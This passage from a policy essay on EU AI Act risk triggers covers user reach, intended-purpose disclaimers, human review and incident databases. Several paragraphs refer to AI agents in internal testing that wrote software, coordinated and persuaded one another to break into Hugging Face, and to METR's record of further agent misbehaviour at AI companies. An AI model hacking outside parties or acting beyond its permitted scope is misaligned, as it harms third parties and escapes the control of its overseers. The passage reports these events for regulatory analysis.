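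A rule based on use would barely apply here, because the attack happened in internal testing and the model that carried out most of it was a research prototype with no intended purpose on the market. The EU Act's research exclusion may exempt such testing altogether. The prototype also had no outside users to count. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, could have been covered because of its commercial uses, but rules about those uses would not have made OpenAI's test environment any safer.

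Defenders of context-based rules could reply that testing is also a use. A legislature could require strict containment whenever a company runs agents on hacking tasks with safeguards turned off, as OpenAI did when it ran such tests. That would be a good rule, but it would need a compute threshold, a general capability score, or some other way to separate frontier agents from a student's homework project.

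Breadth probably contributed too. The agents had to write software, share information, plan and persuade one another to cooperate, which a program that could only scan for one kind of flaw could not have done. However, a developer could train a specialised hacking agent with the same skills, so one incident can't show that breadth was the cause rather than persistence or hacking ability.

### How to count reach

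The EU already lists reach among its criteria for putting a model in the upper tier. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure it. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. Counting indirect exposure would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models.

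Under their proposal, companies that make models available would report user numbers each month, whether or not they developed the models. For a website or app, they would count registered users who sent more than a set number of requests, or internet addresses where no registration is needed. For an API, which lets other software use the model, they would count account holders. One account may serve an app with a million users, so the app's operator would report its own users separately. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model.

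Röttger and colleagues reject two easier methods. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity rather than use, and companies could inflate or suppress some of them. Surveys don't work well either, because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model version is answering them.

They suggest requiring a company to report once it has at least some thousands of users, a threshold they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count toward a model's systemic risk only at a much higher threshold, probably millions of users. There are no good public figures for use within the EU, so they would collect reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

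They include modest models because small biases add up. If a mediocre model with 100 million users gives slanted answers on a political question and changes the mind of one user in a thousand, it has changed the minds of 100,000 people. A much better model with a million users would have to persuade one in ten to have the same effect. The mediocre model can do this without any dangerous capability or bad intentions on the part of its users.

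Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though the study doesn't measure them. They accept that reach alone is not a plausible cause of catastrophes. Adding reach as a criterion could therefore distract a small regulator from more severe dangers. Many duties in the upper tier, such as protecting a model from theft, would also do little about a political slant. It would make more sense to have a separate, lighter set of duties for widely used models, including regular tests for bias and harmful advice.

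The definition also misses many victims, because they never used the system that harmed them.

| Case | Direct users | People or organisations harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Tax officials | Parents and children |
| Nudification apps | People who make the images | People in the images, mainly women and girls |
| ChatGPT, as the states allege | The public | Users and people they attacked |
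| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's own researchers | Hugging Face |

For systems that make or influence decisions about people, a regulator would do better to count the people assessed. The Dutch model would have had small reach by the study's definition but large reach by this measure. The study deliberately leaves out models used in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, which would need their own rules.

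### Disclaimers and human reviewers

A rule that depends on intended purpose gives providers a reason to describe that purpose narrowly. A company could sell a chatbot for every kind of office work, show a recruiter using it in an advertisement, and then forbid hiring uses in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, those terms would not exclude hiring from the intended purpose, because a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes the use. Any limits have to be clear and consistent across the contract, the instructions and the marketing.

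Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Breadth therefore matters even under a rule based on use. For example, a chatbot that can screen job applicants and is advertised for every purpose could be high-risk by default.

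A provider that excludes hiring everywhere but knows that many customers use the product for it is a harder case. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, advises that narrow descriptions won't help if high-risk use is realistic. The draft itself is less strict, because it focuses on how the provider presents the system and treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding.

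The Act partly deals with this by shifting responsibility. A customer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk can take on the provider's duties. That is fair when a large bank does it knowingly, but a small business may not know it has become a provider. Regulators could also require the original provider to act, for example by warning or blocking customers, once it learns that a prohibited use is common.

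It is also easy to claim that a system only assists a human decision. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads the top 50. The recruiter makes every final choice, yet the tool has in effect rejected 950 people. The Dutch authority also had staff review the claims its model flagged, but according to Amnesty they were not told why the model had flagged a claim, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

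The EU does not exempt systems that profile people, which prevents much of this. For other systems, a regulator could ask how often reviewers overrule the system. A low rate is suspicious but not conclusive, since the system may be right. A better check is to hide its recommendation in a random sample of cases and see whether people decide differently. If they do, the system materially influences decisions, even if the provider has documented otherwise.

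Because the study counts users of each specific model, a company could stay below the reach threshold by dividing its users among several nearly identical versions. The regulator should combine the user counts of versions that behave much the same. It should also set a fairly low minimum number of requests for someone to count as a user, as Röttger and colleagues advise, so that casual users are included.

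These checks depend on providers, who decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and on the national authorities that supervise them. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point for this work, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What incident counts leave out

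Individual cases can't show which triggers work best overall, so regulators might turn to databases of incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, most of them based on news stories, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically scanning the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before.

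That increase could mean that AI is causing more harm, more people are using it or journalists have become more interested in it. The total also doesn't separate narrow from general systems. Even if it did, a regulator would still need to know how many people each kind affects. Suppose a database held 300 incidents involving general chatbots with a billion users and 30 involving benefit systems that assessed 3 million people. The benefit systems would have a tenth as many incidents but about 33 times as many per person.

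Incident counts can also hide differences in severity, since a database may list the Dutch scandal and a chatbot's offensive reply as one incident each. Slow or unnoticed harms may never appear in the database. If a biased model shifts public opinion gradually, journalists have no single event to report, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program did the ranking.

Harms inside AI companies are especially easy to miss. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate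 or review the worst. Public databases mostly contain harms that happened after release, so without such records they will make use-based triggers look better than they are.

Rare catastrophes are missing from the record for the simpler reason that the record is short. If a type of system had run for ten years without a disaster, the yearly risk could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same calculation as for a model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task. The most capable agents have existed for far less than ten years, and their abilities change every few months. The absence of a disaster so far is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe, and regulators have to judge the risk from capability tests and near misses such as the July break-in.
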